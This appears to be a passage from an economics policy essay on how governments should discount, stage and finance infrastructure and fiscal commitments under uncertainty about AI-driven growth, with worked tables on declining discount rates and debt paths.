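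The discount rate should also depend on whose consumption grows. In the scenario where all the gains go to capital, most families' living standards barely change, so governments should use a lower discount rate for a school that serves them than total GDP growth would suggest.

AI could affect the benefits of each project differently. A road saves travel time, but that time is worth less to someone who can work in a self-driving car. Self-driving cars could also increase traffic. A power line built for a data centre needs other users if the data centre closes. A school could remain useful even if AI did much of the teaching, because parents would still need a safe place for their children to go and meet other children.

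### Why uncertain growth lowers distant discount rates

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 1998 that a government unsure about future discount rates should use lower rates for more distant years. Suppose growth is equally likely to be zero or 4% for ever, which means a discount rate of either 1% or 5%. The right method is to average the present values, not the rates:

| Years until the benefit | Present value of $100 at 1% | At 5% | Average | Equivalent rate |
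|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $90.53 | $61.39 | $75.96 | 2.8% |
| 50 | $60.80 | $8.72 | $34.76 | 2.1% |
| 100 | $36.97 | $0.76 | $18.87 | 1.7% |

Nearly all the value of a benefit that arrives after a century comes from the future in which growth stopped, because people are poorer there and the benefit matters most to them. The same arithmetic raised the value of the office building when its owner was unsure of the arrival rate.

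A chance of explosive growth therefore changes the result less than one might expect. If there were a 20% chance that AI made people so rich that an extra dollar meant nothing to them, the $100 due in 50 years would lose a fifth of its present value, and the equivalent discount rate would rise from 2.1% to 2.6%. It would be wrong to calculate that rate by averaging in a growth rate of 30%, which would raise it far more.

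The case for a declining discount rate depends on uncertainty about growth lasting. If growth varied at random from year to year, good and bad years would mostly even out over a century, and there would be little reason for the rate to decline. Uncertainty about AI probably does last, because nobody knows whether AI will change the growth rate for a few years or permanently. Since 2003, British government guidance has set a discount rate of 3.5% for the first thirty years of a project and 3% after that, with further cuts for later years.

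A low discount rate gives governments a reason to value the distant future, but it doesn't mean they should build everything now. For example, it may still be better to build a road in stages even if it will be useful for a century.

### Building in stages

The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the British government approved in 2012, protects London from tidal floods without relying on one forecast of sea level. The Environment Agency maintains and improves existing defences first, raises walls along the river later, and expects the Thames Barrier to need replacing around 2070. It tracks ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the walls and how often the barrier closes, and can bring the next stage forward if they change faster than expected. In 2023 the agency moved the deadline for raising some of the walls from 2065 to 2050.

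The important step is to work backwards from the date when the defences would fail. If a new barrier takes 25 years to plan and build, and the sea rises by 8 millimetres a year, the agency has to decide by the time the water is 20 centimetres below the danger level. If the sea rises twice as fast, the deadline comes at 40 centimetres below.

AI may change demand for infrastructure much faster than sea levels rise. Suppose a power line takes ten years to plan and build. If electricity demand grows by 5% a year, the government has to start when demand reaches 61% of existing capacity to finish the line before capacity runs out. If data centres raise growth to 15%, it has to start at 25%, when another line would seem clearly unnecessary. But if it has already bought the land and obtained the permits, and construction takes only three years, it can wait until demand reaches 66% of capacity, even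 at 15% growth.

But preparing for a later stage can cost too much. Suppose building towers strong enough for a second set of cables adds $30 million to the cost of the line now. If the second set is needed in ten years, the government could then add it for $20 million instead of building a separate line for $100 million. At a discount rate of 3%, the stronger towers are worth buying only if the chance of needing the second set is above about 50%.

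A road authority can buy enough land for four lanes and build two. An education department can build a core school with space for extra classrooms, or lease temporary classrooms while it learns how many families will stay. In both cases the land is worth securing early, since it may later become much more expensive or be built on. If the extra lanes or classrooms aren't needed, the government can sell the spare land.

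### Windfalls and promises

Booms often make this kind of patience politically difficult, because voters tend to welcome tax cuts after good news but resist tax rises when the news turns bad. In 2001, CBO projected surpluses of $5.6 trillion, according to Bales. Kung, Lustig and Paron say that tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a couple of years.

Suppose a government expects AI to reduce its primary deficit from 2.5% of GDP to 0.5%, and is thinking of promising the difference in advance as tax cuts or higher pensions. With interest and growth as in the first example, its debt after ten years would be:

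| | AI improves the budget | AI doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| It makes the promise now | 120% | 139% |
| It makes no promise | 100% | 120% |

If a government promises to share extra revenue that then doesn't arrive, it has to borrow more or take back something people have planned around. It can avoid this by waiting for the revenue and then sharing it through yearly payments. People may come to depend on those payments too, but a lower payment in a bad year is easier to explain than a cut to a guaranteed pension.

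It is harder to justify waiting to help people who have already lost their jobs. Dynan and colleagues note that much of the discussion about helping Americans hurt by Chinese competition came after the damage had become entrenched. If AI makes a few owners very rich, they might also gain enough political power to block new taxes. Former CBO director Douglas Elmendorf told The Center Square in July that there was no sign of Congress grappling with AI's effect on taxes and spending.

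Dynan and colleagues suggest starting small with policies such as retraining, support for people who take lower-paid jobs, or public purchases of shares. Congress could also pass laws now that take effect automatically if unemployment stays above a set rate or capital's share of income exceeds a set level. An ordinary recession, unrelated to AI, could set off the unemployment trigger. Temporary help for workers would do little harm in that case, but a permanent benefit would be hard to withdraw, so lawmakers should decide in advance when the help will end.
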